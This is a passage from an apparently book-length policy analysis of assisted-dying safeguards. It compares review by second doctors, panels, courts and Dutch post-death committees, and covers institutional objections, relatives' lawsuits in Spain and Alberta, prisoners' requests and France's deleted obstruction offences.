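A longer wait doesn't help much if the only assessor has misjudged the applicant, because he may make the same mistake two weeks later. Most laws therefore require someone else to review the request. The reviewer may be a second doctor, a panel or commission, a court, or a committee that reads the file after the death.

### Four kinds of review

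The table's examples of review before death come from the bill for England and Wales, which provided for a judge at one stage and a panel at another. The example of review after death is from the Netherlands.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What a refusal means | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor | The first doctor | The applicant, and information from people who treat her | The request stops | The applicant can seek another doctor's opinion |
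| Panel | A commissioner appoints the pool of members and refers each case | The doctors' reports, at least one of the doctors and usually the applicant | No certificate, so no assisted death | The applicant, on narrow legal grounds |
| Court | The court assigns a judge | The doctors' statements and any witnesses the judge hears | No court approval, so no assisted death | The applicant, to a higher court |
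| Committee after death | Ministers appoint the members | The file that the doctor submits | The doctor may face prosecution or discipline | Nobody, though the doctor can defend herself in any later case |

A second doctor is the quickest and cheapest of these checks, but the first doctor may pick someone who tends to agree with him. Laws also differ on whether a negative second opinion blocks the request. Under the English and Welsh bill, it would have done so unless another doctor disagreed with it. Dutch law requires a doctor to consult a colleague but not to get the colleague's agreement, so some psychiatric patients received an assisted death although their doctors disagreed about their capacity.

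### Two doctors and a panel

Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in October 2024. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live request an assisted death. A human rights memorandum by the UK Government explains how the final version would have worked.

A coordinating doctor would assess the applicant and, if satisfied, refer her to an independent doctor, who would assess her at least seven days later. A commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge appointed by the prime minister, would then refer her case to a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The panel would have to hear from at least one of the doctors and, barring exceptional circumstances, from the applicant. It could also question anyone else and ask for reports. If it granted a certificate, she would usually wait another 14 days before confirming her request.

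An applicant whom the panel refused could ask the commissioner to reconsider, but only on the grounds that the decision contained an error of law, was irrational or was procedurally unfair. If the commissioner agreed, a different panel would decide the case afresh. If not, the applicant could seek judicial review in the High Court, which normally examines whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was right. If a panel refused a woman because it reasonably but mistakenly suspected her son of pressuring her, she would have had little chance of overturning the refusal.

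Nobody would have had a similar right to challenge an approval. A brother who knew about a threat could have sought judicial review, but he would first have had to persuade the court that he was entitled to bring the case. The government defended this on the ground that lengthy legal challenges could use up the little time applicants have left. That is a real danger, but the bill's own appeal route could correct only wrongful refusals, not approvals that would lead to coerced deaths.

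### Why the judge was dropped

The original bill required a High Court judge to approve every request, which was supposed to make the law the strictest of its kind in the world. In March 2025, the committee of MPs examining the bill voted 15 to 7 to remove this requirement. Fox (2025), in *MPs vote to scrap High Court judge approval in assisted dying bill*, reports Leadbeater's two reasons. She had heard evidence that automatic hearings would put pressure on the courts, and witnesses wanted psychiatrists and social workers to help assess capacity and detect coercion. Mark Mardell wrote in *Prospect* magazine that both supporters and opponents seemed to find the original plan wildly impractical.

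Independent Nurse's *Assisted dying bill critics slam new bid to replace high court approval* reports that Leadbeater called the new arrangement "Judge Plus". The argument from expertise seems good. When nobody contests an application, a judge may hear only from people who support it, whereas a social worker might notice that one relative controls the applicant's money, visitors and meals.

Opponents objected that MPs had backed the bill because of a safeguard that was now being removed. Danny Kruger, a Conservative, suggested that 60 MPs had cited the judge as a reason for their support. He called the panel a "weird creature" and complained that it would become involved at the end of the process rather than when the patient first asked. A group of 26 Labour opponents called it an "unaccountable quango". But two MPs on the committee who had voted against the bill supported removing the judge.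 One of them, Jack Abbott, said that legal professionals can't also be expected to be experts in psychiatry or palliative care.

### What critics said of the panel

The most detailed criticism came from Sir James Munby, a former president of the High Court's Family Division, who took no position on whether to legalise assisted dying. He had already criticised the plan for a judge, and his *Assisted Dying: What Role for the Panel?* (2025) finds much the same fault with the panel that replaced it. The panel had to be satisfied that nobody had pressured the applicant, but the bill gave it poor means of finding out. The bill made nobody responsible for challenging the doctors' evidence or for investigating independently. A minister had told MPs that the panel could neither compel witnesses to attend nor take evidence under oath. The bill also did not require anyone to notify the applicant's relatives,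 who might know about a threat.

Munby also thought the panel would be rushed. Based on mental health tribunals, the government assumed each case would take three hours, so a panel could decide two a day. Munby found it hard to imagine the Family Division setting aside less than a day for a comparable case. He accepted that a panel with several kinds of expertise had advantages, but warned of "group-think".

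Munby wanted an independent investigation in every case, perhaps by the Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who represents vulnerable people in court. An investigator might find the safeguarding report that both doctors had missed. He also wanted public hearings and the participation of other people, but these would create new dangers. If the panel notified the woman's son, he would learn that she was about to answer questions about him. A relative who opposed her decision could use the hearing to cause delays until she died. An investigator with access to confidential records could avoid some of these problems if the investigation took days rather than months.

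### The defeat of the bill

The House of Commons passed the bill in 2025 by 23 votes, but opponents in the House of Lords held it up. It ran out of time in April 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *Assisted dying Bill returns to Parliament* (2026). Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, reintroduced it in June. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill resources* explains that the new version was materially identical apart from three minor amendments. Most of the earlier criticisms of the panel therefore still applied.

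On 11 September 2026, after a four-hour debate, MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. It would have won the vote if nine of its opponents had supported it. The Associated Press reports that opponents called the bill unsafe and unworkable, citing coercion and weak safeguards for disabled people. Zubir Ahmed, the surgeon who had also criticised access to care, told MPs that he was wrong as often as he was right when judging whether someone had six months to live. Janet Daby, who had previously supported the bill, said she had not been entirely comfortable doing so. Edwards called the existing law too cruel and unjust to stand.

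The government was neutral, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote because he didn't want to influence the debate unduly. MPs were voting on the whole bill, so the result does not show that they preferred a judge to a panel. Some would have opposed assisted dying whoever reviewed the requests.

### Review after death in the Netherlands

Dutch doctors must report every assisted death, and one of five regional committees then reviews it. A lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor judge each case. The committees nominate members, and ministers appoint them for four years but may not influence their judgments. The members read reports by the reporting doctor and the consultant (the independent doctor who gave a second opinion), parts of the medical record, and the patient's written request if there was one.

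In 2025 the committees received 10,341 reports, almost 6 per cent of all deaths in the country, according to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*. Their legal staff provisionally sorted 95 per cent as raising no questions. A full committee still judged each of those cases online, without a meeting. In 23 cases, committees asked the doctor, and occasionally the consultant, to answer questions in person.

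They found that doctors had breached the legal criteria in seven cases, two of them from 2024. Five cases concerned how the doctor had carried out the act, one concerned the consultation, and one concerned the extra caution that psychiatric cases require. There were six such cases the year before, according to the Dutch health minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Hermans, 2026).

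Supporters can cite these numbers as evidence that Dutch doctors follow the rules, and they are probably right about steps that leave a clear record. The numbers are much weaker evidence about coercion because, as in Australia, a coerced applicant who had convinced both doctors would leave a reassuring file. They also don't cover blocked exits, because the committees do not see refused requests. The annual report suggests that refusals may outnumber assisted deaths.

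The prospect of a later review can still deter carelessness, since prosecutors and the health inspectorate learn of any breach. Reviewers can also use their findings to teach consultants. In 2025 the committees noticed that consultants often failed to speak to patients alone. They raised this with the organisation that trains most consultants, covered it in training sessions and had it mentioned in a newsletter.

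In one of the seven cases, a doctor introduced the consultant to a woman with dementia and stayed for the whole conversation. She looked questioningly at the doctor several times when the consultant asked her something, and the committee could not rule out that his presence had influenced her. The doctor said he had learned from the case, which may protect his future patients, but nobody could interview the woman again.

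In *Mortier v Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a country could in principle rely on a review after death, but held that independence matters more when nobody reviews the case beforehand. It criticised the Belgian review board for not being independent of the doctor who had performed the euthanasia. The UK Government argued that its panel would do better because it would act while the person was still alive.

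### What three checks would achieve

Three reviews are probably safer than one, but how much safer depends on how often each reviewer errs and whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Nobody knows the real rates, so the inputs below are invented.

Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 requests are coerced, which makes 20 coerced requests and 980 free ones. Each check catches 60 per cent of the coerced requests that reach it and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of the free ones. A request must pass every check, and the checks make their errors independently. After three checks:

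coerced requests that pass = 20 × 0.4³ ≈ 1.3

free requests refused = 980 × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 86

The checks also stop about 18.7 coerced requests, so they refuse about 104 requests in total. Around 82 per cent of those refusals are wrong, even though each check wrongly refuses only 3 in 100 free requests. This happens because free requests are much more common than coerced ones.

| Independent checks | Coerced requests that pass | Free requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
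|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 58 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 86 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 112 | 85% |

Each extra check refuses almost as many free people as the one before it, but prevents fewer coerced deaths because fewer coerced requests remain.

If the three checks always agree, perhaps because the later reviewers adopt the first doctor's opinion, then 8 coerced requests pass and about 29 free ones are refused, the same as with a single check. The second and third reviews add delay and expense and may give the public false confidence, but they don't add wrongful refusals. When every reviewer has a veto, making them more independent prevents more coerced deaths but also blocks more free people.

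If three independent reviewers decided by majority instead, about 7 coerced requests would pass and fewer than 3 free ones would be refused. That is better than a single check on both counts, but it allows more than five times as many coerced deaths as giving each reviewer a veto.

### How bad is each error?

To choose between these results, someone has to compare the harm of a coerced death with the harm of a blocked exit. For *N* requests, the general formula is:

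expected harm = *N* × [*c* × *m* × *D* + (1 − *c*) × *r* × *B*]

Here *c* is the share of requests that are coerced, *m* is the chance that a coerced request passes the whole procedure, and *r* is the chance that a free request fails it. *D* is the harm of a coerced death and *B* the harm of a blocked exit. If there are *n* independent checks, each catching a share *d* of coerced requests and wrongly refusing a share *f* of free ones, then:

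*m* = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

*r* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the checks always agree, *m* is simply 1 − *d* and *r* is *f*, however many checks there are.

If a coerced death is 10 times as bad as a blocked exit, the inputs above give an expected harm of 109 for one check, 90 for two and 98 for three, so two checks are best. If a coerced death is 20 times as bad, three checks are best. If the two errors are equally bad, having no checks gives the lowest expected harm, because even one check blocks more people than it saves. Few people would accept having no checks, and the formula leaves out a good reason to reject that option, which is that more relatives might then try coercion.

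Disagreement about these weights is partly moral. An opponent of assisted dying may hold that a state which approves a coerced death takes part in a killing, whereas a state which wrongly refuses a request only fails to relieve suffering. That would justify a high value of *D*. A supporter may reply that refusal isn't passive, because the state threatens to punish willing doctors and so forces a competent person to endure what she has decided to leave. Someone who gives a coerced death infinite weight will find no finite number of fallible checks sufficient, because the expected number of coerced deaths will stay above zero.

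Whether a third check is worthwhile also depends on how common coercion is. If only 0.2 per cent of requests were coerced, a coerced death would have to be at least about 147 times as bad as a blocked exit to justify the check, compared with about 14 times in the original example. Better measurement of coercion could therefore settle some disagreements that look purely moral.

Death is irreversible and some refusals are not, so a blocked exit can carry less weight when the applicant has time to appeal and the appeal can correct the mistake. Under the English and Welsh bill, an applicant could seek another opinion if the independent doctor refused her. If everyone refused at that stage did so, and the new doctor had the same error rates, the number of free people blocked would fall from 86 to about 59. Coerced deaths would rise from 1.3 to 2, because someone who is coerced into applying can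 also be coerced into appealing.

### What makes checks independent

Reviewers are unlikely to be independent if one of them chooses the other. Colleagues may stop consulting a doctor who often disagrees with them. The English and Welsh bill did not solve this problem for the second doctor, but the panel's members would have come from a pool that the commissioner appointed. Dutch doctors nearly always find their consultant through a national programme that trains doctors for the role. When two people who are close ask to die together, each must see a different consultant.

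Reviewers also need separate evidence. If a son falsely tells the first doctor that his mother has always wanted to die, and the doctor writes this in her file, a panel that relies on the file may repeat the lie. It might learn more by talking to her home carer or looking at her safeguarding records.

Even reviewers who have never met can make the same mistakes, because some coerced people are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that each interview catches 90 per cent of the 10 coerced applicants who are easy to spot, but only 30 per cent of the other 10, who have rehearsed. A single interview still catches 60 per cent on average, but three interviews now miss 3.4 coerced requests instead of 1.3, nearly all of them from people who had rehearsed. If a search of records replaced the third interview and caught 60 per cent of both groups, the procedure would miss only 2. A third reviewer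 is therefore more useful if she examines different evidence from the others.

A reviewer may be reluctant to disagree with the first doctor if they share an employer, particularly if that doctor is her manager. A reviewer paid only if a request succeeds has a reason to approve it, and one whose hospital loses income when a patient dies has a reason to refuse. Paying the same fee for either answer removes the most direct incentive. The Dutch committees require the consultant to have no personal, organisational, hierarchical or financial relationship with the first doctor.

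It can be hard to combine independence with a useful discussion. In another of the seven Dutch cases, a psychiatrist who was willing to end a patient's life knew the psychiatrist giving the second opinion well, privately and professionally. To keep their judgments separate, she had another clinician request the opinion and never discussed it with the second psychiatrist. The committee accepted that he could form his own view, but it still found a breach because she had not tested her view against his. It suggested that she could have chosen an independent consultant who was also a psychiatrist.

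### Looking for a willing doctor

Independent checks protect people much less if an applicant can keep replacing a doctor who refuses. Suppose a coerced applicant needs only one approval and can try three doctors, each of whom would catch 60 per cent of coerced requests. On average, 15.7 of the 20 coerced applicants would find a doctor who approved, as would almost every free applicant. If all three doctors had to agree, an average of 1.3 coerced requests would pass.

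Many patients in the Netherlands receive help to die from a doctor other than their own. Doctors connected with the Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a clinic that receives many psychiatric requests, reported 1,460 assisted deaths in 2025, about 14 per cent of the national total. They reported 55 per cent of the deaths on psychiatric grounds and 36 per cent of those involving dementia. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie say the clinic often becomes involved when a patient's own doctor finds the request too complicated. Some doctors also refer patients because they object to euthanasia on principle or will provide it only to the dying.

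This is evidence that people change doctors, but not that they are evading justified refusals. A patient whose doctor never performs euthanasia has no exit unless she can go elsewhere. The clinic has also turned down most of the psychiatric requests it receives, so it doesn't approve everyone other doctors decline. To find out whether patients are getting around good safeguards, researchers would need to know why each earlier doctor refused and whether the later one knew. The single case of the Ontario woman who died on the evening of a hurried new assessment, despite an earlier assessor's doubts, shows that this can happen, but not how often.

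A related concern is that a few like-minded doctors might handle most of the difficult cases and review one another. In the Netherlands, 19 people under 30 received euthanasia on psychiatric grounds in 2025, and 17 different doctors carried it out, so no single doctor dominated. But the published figures don't show whether a small number of consultants or psychiatrists reviewed many of those cases.

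The clinic's influence on other doctors is growing too. At the end of 2025, 21 care organisations had a standing adviser from the clinic, up from 5 a year earlier, according to the Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld*. These advisers do not replace the independent consultant, and they may help hesitant doctors follow the rules. They could also spread one organisation's view of what counts as a good request.

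The committees already pay special attention to travelling doctors who perform euthanasia on patients they haven't treated and who don't work with the clinic, and they discuss every such case at a meeting. A regulator could also publish, without names, how often the same pairs of doctors assess patients together and how often they disagree. Frequent pairing would not prove a problem, since a rural area may have only two willing doctors. But if a pair had agreed on several hundred requests in a row, someone should check whether the second opinion was adding anything. To prevent shopping among doctors without trapping patients, the rules could let an applicant try again but require each new assessor to read the earlier refusals and answer them in writing.

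## How exits are blocked, and the rules against it

Some applicants never find a first doctor, so rules about trying a second or third don't affect them. Others find a willing doctor but live in a care home that won't let the doctor in. A relative may go to court to stop an applicant, or a prison may control whom she meets. Any of these can block an exit without anyone deciding that the applicant lacks capacity or is under pressure.

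Small obstacles add up. Suppose 100 people qualify for an assisted death and firmly want one. If 90 per cent of them learn that they qualify, 80 per cent of those find a willing doctor, 90 per cent of those can meet him where they live, and 85 per cent of those live long enough to finish the paperwork, the share who get through is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55

The other 45 have no exit, although nobody assessed them and refused.

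### Finding a doctor

For *Access to voluntary assisted dying in Victoria* (2023), White and colleagues interviewed 32 family caregivers and one patient about 28 people who had sought an assisted death. Most spoke well of the process once they had a helpful doctor, but some had struggled to find one. They also complained about how long the application took, institutions that objected, and rules that stopped doctors from raising the subject or consulting by video. The study could not include people who had never heard of the law.

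The problem with video comes from a federal law against promoting suicide online. In 2023 Australia's Federal Court ruled that "suicide" in that law includes assisted dying, so doctors risk prosecution if they discuss the details by phone or video. A patient who lives hundreds of kilometres from the nearest willing doctor has to travel or wait for a visit.

France's 2026 law also forbids people to make or confirm a request by video, but the Assemblée nationale's final text requires the doctor to visit anyone who can't travel. Meeting in person makes it easier to check that nobody is listening, though the visits depend on doctors having time for long journeys.

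### When doctors may not mention it

Victoria's 2017 law forbade health practitioners to raise assisted dying with a patient unless the patient asked about it. South Australia later copied the rule. The advisory panel that designed the Victorian law wanted to ensure each request came from the patient, because patients often take a doctor's suggestion as advice. The ban protects someone like Anna, who would be worse off just for having to decline an offer.

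But patients who don't know about the law can't ask about it. These patients are probably more likely to speak little English or have nobody to discuss death with. The ban can also mislead patients who do ask for help. If a woman tells her doctor that she can't go on like this and asks what her options are, he can describe hospice care and her right to refuse treatment. If he stops there, she may reasonably think he has listed everything the law allows.

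Western Australia lets doctors raise assisted dying if they explain treatment and palliative care in the same conversation. In 2023–24, assisted deaths made up about 1.6 per cent of all deaths there, roughly twice the share in Victoria. The difference is only weak evidence that Victoria's ban on doctors raising the subject keeps people uninformed, because Victoria also required a government permit for each case. A higher number of assisted deaths also doesn't show that more people got what they freely wanted.

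In 2025 Victoria's parliament voted to replace the ban with a rule like Western Australia's, as part of the reforms that will shorten the waiting period. Doctors who object to assisted dying will also have to give patients basic information about it. Anna will lose some protection, but a doctor who must describe the alternatives at the same time is less likely to sound like he is recommending death.

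### Hospitals and care homes that refuse

Some hospitals, hospices and care homes forbid assisted dying on their premises. White and colleagues conducted 28 interviews in Victoria, and *The impact on patients of objections by institutions to assisted dying* (2023) analyses the 17 in which families described such an objection. Institutions had interfered with assessments, pharmacy deliveries and the assisted death itself. Some patients had to move, and some had to choose between continuing their application and receiving palliative care. The effect on patients depended partly on where they lived, how ill they were and how assertive their families were.

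*A qualitative study of experiences of institutional objection to medical assistance in dying in Canada* (Close et al., 2023) drew on 48 interviews with assessors, coordinators and family caregivers in three provinces. Institutions usually objected on religious grounds or because of their philosophy of palliative care, and often did not make their position clear to patients. Many had softened their policies, partly because staff and families pressed them to. Others, mostly faith-based, still made patients leave the building to be assessed or to die, a practice known as forced transfer.

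Neither study can show how common these problems are, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to be interviewed. The researchers also did not interview managers of the objecting institutions. But both studies describe similar harms, and a forced transfer is hard on someone in severe pain. In 2023 Samantha O'Neill, who had cancer, had to leave a Catholic hospital in Vancouver for her assisted death. Her family sued the province and the hospital's operator in 2024, arguing that a publicly funded hospital may not impose its religious beliefs on patients in this way.

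Institutions also have a serious case for refusing to take part. Founders set up a hospice to care for the dying in a particular way, and staff may choose to work there because they share that purpose. Some patients also want a place where nobody is helped to die. In France, an amendment on the Assemblée nationale website argued that forcing institutions to take part would violate freedom of conscience, religion and organisation, and noted that French law lets a private hospital refuse to perform abortions if patients can obtain them elsewhere. *Amendement N°AS484* (Casterman, Sicard and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in proposing that private health institutions be allowed to refuse, but deputies rejected it in June 2026.

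The comparison with abortion supports a hospital's refusal more than a care home's. A woman seeking an abortion can usually travel to another hospital and go home afterwards. A permanent care home resident is already at home and may be too ill to go anywhere. Queensland's law reflects this difference by requiring care homes to let practitioners in to see permanent residents. A hospital may transfer a patient unless a doctor decides that the transfer would be unreasonable, for example because the journey would cause her serious harm.

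This seems a fair compromise, because it lets a hospice keep its character in most cases without evicting anyone from her home. It works better if institutions publish their policies, so patients can consider them before moving in. But a patient in a region with only one hospital still has no real choice.

### The case of Noelia Castillo

A relative's lawsuit can delay euthanasia for much longer than an institution's refusal can. Noelia Castillo, a 25-year-old Catalan woman who was paraplegic, asked for euthanasia under Spain's law. The Catalan commission approved her request on 18 July 2024, and she was due to die on 2 August. Her father sued with the help of Abogados Cristianos, a Christian legal group, and a judge suspended the procedure on 1 August.

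Her father argued that mental illness had impaired her ability to decide. He also gave the court her handwritten request to postpone the euthanasia, which a notary had recorded. Such a document could show that she was having doubts or that someone had pressed her to stay alive. A judge would have to question her privately to find out which.

In March 2025 a Barcelona court dismissed the father's claim because he had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case. On 19 September the High Court of Justice of Catalonia ruled that he had standing but rejected his arguments and upheld the approval. Early in 2026 Spain's Supreme Court and Constitutional Court declined to hear his appeals, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to halt the euthanasia. Castillo died in late March. According to Radiocable's *El fallo del Supremo legitimando que familiares recurran una eutanasia* (2026),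 her father had blocked her assisted death for 20 months.

The courts took all that time to confirm a decision the commission had already made. Her persistence is good evidence that her wish was lasting, but nobody had designed the lawsuit as a waiting period, and it took more than six times as long as Canada's 90 days.

Vázquez (2026), in *La madre de Noelia Castillo presenta una queja a la ONU*, reports that Castillo's mother has asked the United Nations whether Spain protected her daughter as a victim of gender-based violence. Her complaint does not dispute how Spain applied its euthanasia law. laSexta's *La madre de Noelia Castillo pide a la ONU que investigue* (2026) adds her claim that her daughter lacked effective psychiatric care and real alternatives. If she is right, Spain delayed a competent request for 20 months and also failed to provide help that might have changed it.

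### WV v MV

A similar dispute in Alberta ended sooner. In *WV v MV* (2024), a father tried to stop the assisted death of his 27-year-old daughter, who lived with him. One of her first two assessors had found her ineligible, and a third then approved her. Her father believed her conditions were psychological and did not qualify. A judge granted him a temporary injunction the day before she was due to die.

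In March 2024 Justice Colin Feasby decided to lift the injunction. He would not review the clinicians' findings, because the law leaves eligibility to them, and he did not make the daughter reveal her diagnosis or her reasons. He accepted that her father had raised a serious issue and would suffer irreparable harm if she died, but concluded that her autonomy and dignity mattered more. The injunction stayed in force so that her father could appeal, and the Court of Appeal extended it. Her father dropped the appeal in June, more than four months after the date originally set for her death.

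Feasby's approach protected the daughter's privacy and avoided a second medical assessment in court. It also meant nobody outside the process examined whether the third assessor was right to disagree with the one who had refused her. The Catalan High Court did consider the father's evidence, which protects better against a mistaken approval but takes longer.

### Who should be able to object, and for how long?

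A relative who knows about a threat needs a way to report it, but if any objection can suspend the procedure, she effectively has a veto.

Spain's Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Francesc Augé, another Catalan whose father had gone to court. According to TodoAlicante (2025), the commission had approved euthanasia for Augé, a legally competent adult, and the first court held that being his father was not enough to give standing. In May 2026 the Supreme Court's judges voted 23 to 9 to let people with a "particularly close connection" sue (Ara, *The Supreme Court allows people with a "close connection" to request to stop euthanasia*, 2026).

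According to Sur in English's *Spanish Supreme Court rules parents can legally appeal against a child's euthanasia* (2026), a relative who appeals must have a close and active emotional bond with the applicant and present reasonable evidence that a safeguard failed, for example because the applicant lacked capacity. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that an administrative body should not have the last word on an irreversible decision. The dissenting judges considered allowing such appeals an intolerable intrusion into personal autonomy.

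Augé's case went back to Barcelona, and his father then withdrew. Público's *La Justicia desbloquea la eutanasia de Francesc Augé* (2026) reports that the court closed the case in October 2026, more than two years after the approval. The lawsuit had blocked the euthanasia for most of that time, although no court had found a fault in the approval.

French legislators chose almost the opposite rule. Only the applicant can challenge a doctor's decision, except that a legal guardian has two days to contest an approval for someone under their protection. The French palliative care society (SFAP) objects in *« Aide à mourir »* (2026) that relatives have no recourse before the death and can only sue the carers afterwards. A brother with proof of a threat could still tell the doctor, who must end the procedure on finding that there was pressure. But if the doctor doesn't believe him, the brother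 can't ask a judge to end it.

| Place | Who can go to court against an approval | Delay in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Close relatives with reasonable evidence that a safeguard failed | 20 months (Castillo); about two years (Augé) |
| Alberta | A father was able to seek an injunction, but the judge would not review eligibility | More than four months (*WV v MV*) |
| France | Only a legal guardian, within two days | None yet |

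Spain's test for standing seems reasonable, since it requires evidence of a specific failure rather than disapproval, but the courts take too long. Suppose relatives challenge 100 approvals and are right in 5 cases. If each case takes 20 months, the other 95 applicants wait a combined 158 years or so. If each takes three weeks, they wait about five and a half years. Suppose the faster courts miss one of the 5 justified objections. The slower process then prevents one more coerced death but adds about 153 years of unwanted life, spread over 95 people. Most applicants with a terminal illness would die before the slower courts decided.

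Spain's Supreme Court called delay an added source of suffering and asked for measures to speed up euthanasia cases, according to Público's *El Tribunal Supremo pide acortar los plazos de los procesos judiciales* (2026). One such measure would be to give a relative a few days to file evidence and the court two or three weeks to hear it, with the applicant interviewed alone. An appeal would then suspend the euthanasia only if a higher court thought the ruling was probably wrong. Giving standing to organisations would be harder to justify, because they may oppose every approval and usually don't know the applicant personally.

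### Prisoners who ask to die

Prisons come closer than any other existing institution to complete control over a person's life. A prison authority can make a prisoner's life unbearable and also decide whether the prisoner is allowed to die. The host of an uploaded mind could have both powers.

Frank Van Den Bleeken had been detained in Belgium for about 30 years for violent sexual crimes, including a murder. After failing to get a transfer to a specialist clinic in the Netherlands, he asked for euthanasia on the grounds of unbearable psychological suffering. In 2014 the authorities agreed to let him leave prison to die. Days before the planned date in January 2015, his doctors pulled out, and the justice minister announced that Van Den Bleeken would move to a new psychiatric centre in Ghent.

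Nadia lacked a suitable flat, but it was doubtful whether a single agent had both withheld support and offered her death. There is much less doubt in a prison, where the state confines the person, decides on treatment and has to authorise the exit. If Belgium had gone ahead with a prisoner's assisted death, it would have helped him die before providing the treatment he had asked for.

In his 2019–20 annual report, Canada's Correctional Investigator, Ivan Zinger, discussed three assisted deaths of federal prisoners and called for a moratorium on assisted deaths inside penitentiaries. One of the men, who was terminally ill and serving a two-year sentence, chose an assisted death after the parole board refused to release him. If he would rather have died naturally at home, the prison system had taken that option away.

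But a ban on assisted dying in prison would also trap people whose suffering has little to do with prison. In Spain, Marin Eugen Sabau shot several people in 2021 and became tetraplegic when police shot him. He requested euthanasia while in custody awaiting trial. His victims asked the courts to postpone it until after the trial, but the judges held that his rights outweighed the victims' interest in seeing him tried. He died in August 2022. This was a real loss for the victims, but making him live in that condition for a trial would have come close to punishing him before a verdict.

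Swiss prisoners can seek assisted suicide through private right-to-die associations, which are independent of the prison system. Peter Vogt, an offender in indefinite detention, asked one for help in 2018. The cantons, which run the prisons, agreed in principle in 2020 that prisoners may have assisted suicide, and the first known case followed in 2023. An outside association has no reason to want the prisoner dead or to keep him serving his sentence, but it depends on the prison to let its staff in.

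The authorities can reduce the conflict of interest by having people who don't work for the prison service assess the request. They should also set a deadline for offering any treatment, transfer or compassionate release that the prisoner is owed and would accept. He may still want to die once he has it. Without a deadline, the prison would have a second way to block him, because it could postpone his request indefinitely by failing to provide the treatment.

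### Force-feeding hunger strikers

Prison authorities sometimes force-feed hunger strikers to keep them alive. This takes away the prisoners' means of protest and their control over their bodies. Most hunger strikers don't want to die and are trying to win a concession, so the authorities can often end the strike by negotiating instead.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta says doctors should never force-feed a prisoner who has competently refused food. Courts have disagreed on the issue. In 1990 Spain's Constitutional Court allowed the force-feeding of prisoners on hunger strike because, it reasoned, the state has a special duty to protect the lives of people in its custody. In *Home Secretary v Robb* (1995), an English court held that prison staff could respect a competent prisoner's refusal of food. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted force-feeding when it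 is medically necessary and the authorities follow proper safeguards, but in *Nevmerzhitsky v Ukraine* (2005) it found that the way guards had force-fed a prisoner amounted to torture.

Opponents of euthanasia later cited the Spanish ruling when they challenged the country's euthanasia law (Raga I Vives, 2024). The Constitutional Court upheld the law, answering that the right to life isn't absolute. Sabau was therefore able to get help to die while in the custody of a state that may force-feed its prisoners. One can defend the difference, since a hunger striker may be healthy and hope to live, whereas Sabau's injuries were permanent. But a duty to protect prisoners' lives is a poor reason to override a competent refusal if the authority invoking that duty also controls the conditions the prisoner is protesting.

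### The French offences that Parliament deleted

French deputies tried to protect the new right to assisted dying by making it a crime to obstruct it. The Sénat's law committee noted that the offence was modelled on the existing one for abortion. It would have punished people who blocked access to a place where assisted dying happens, threatened or pressured patients or staff, or deliberately spread misleading medical claims to deter people. The maximum penalty would have been two years in prison and a fine of 30,000 euros.

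Opponents objected that deputies had made obstruction an offence in 2025 but refused to punish people who incite someone to ask for death. Franceinfo's *Les députés valident le délit d'entrave au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the deputies kept the obstruction offence and added one of incitement. Anyone who pressured a person into an assisted death would have faced up to one year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros.

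Neither offence is in the final law, because a committee deleted the whole article in June. The text that deputies adopted on 15 July marks it as "Supprimé" (deleted). In *Amendement N° AS60*, Dubré-Chirat, Rousset and colleagues (2026) said the deletion would help reach a compromise on the bill and keep criminal law out of an intimate decision. Others objected to the obstruction offence itself. In *Amendement N° AS58*, Bazin, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) feared that prosecutors might charge suicide-prevention groups, and in *Amendement N° AS357*, Gruet, de Maistre and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect people who voice legitimate reservations or warnings.

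Deputies then rejected an amendment, dated 18 June, that would have restored both offences. In *Amendement N°1339*, Rousseau, Simonnet and colleagues (2026) argued that the two offences together would protect a person's choice symmetrically. But blocking a request would have carried twice the punishment of pushing someone into one, which is hard to defend if a coerced death is the worse outcome.

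Firmin Le Bodo (2026), in *Amendement N°AS481*, argued that existing offences, including threats, harassment, violence and abuse of weakness, already cover pressure in both directions. The argument is mostly convincing for the son who threatens his mother. Abuse of weakness already carries up to three years in prison, more than the deleted incitement offence. The argument is less convincing for someone whose website makes false medical claims to frighten patients away, because that person may never threaten or even meet a patient.

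Deputies passed the law by 291 votes to 241, according to Robillard. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld it with three reservations, which bind those who apply the law. AP-HP's *Conseil Constitutionnel* (2026), a summary by the Paris public hospitals, explains them. Doctors must take a legal guardian's observations into account, and nobody may compel a pharmacist to take part. A private institution may refuse to host an assisted death that is manifestly contrary to its mission, as long as other institutions can meet local needs and the patient still gets access.

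The third reservation gives institutions much of what deputies had refused them in June. The final text requires institutions to admit the professionals who assess a resident, and the reservation appears to cover only the assisted death. A resident could therefore complete the assessment in her room but have to leave the building for the assisted death.

### Laws against inducing a request

Other places have kept specific offences.

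| Place | Inducing someone to ask | Inducing someone to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Up to 20 years in prison | No specific offence |
| Victoria | Up to 5 years | No specific offence |
| Queensland | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| France, February 2026 version | Up to 1 year | Up to 2 years |
| France, final law | No specific offence | No specific offence |

Queensland makes it an offence to use dishonesty or coercion to make a person request assisted dying or revoke a request. This wording excludes ordinary persuasion and is more precise than the French drafts, which referred to "pressure" without defining it.

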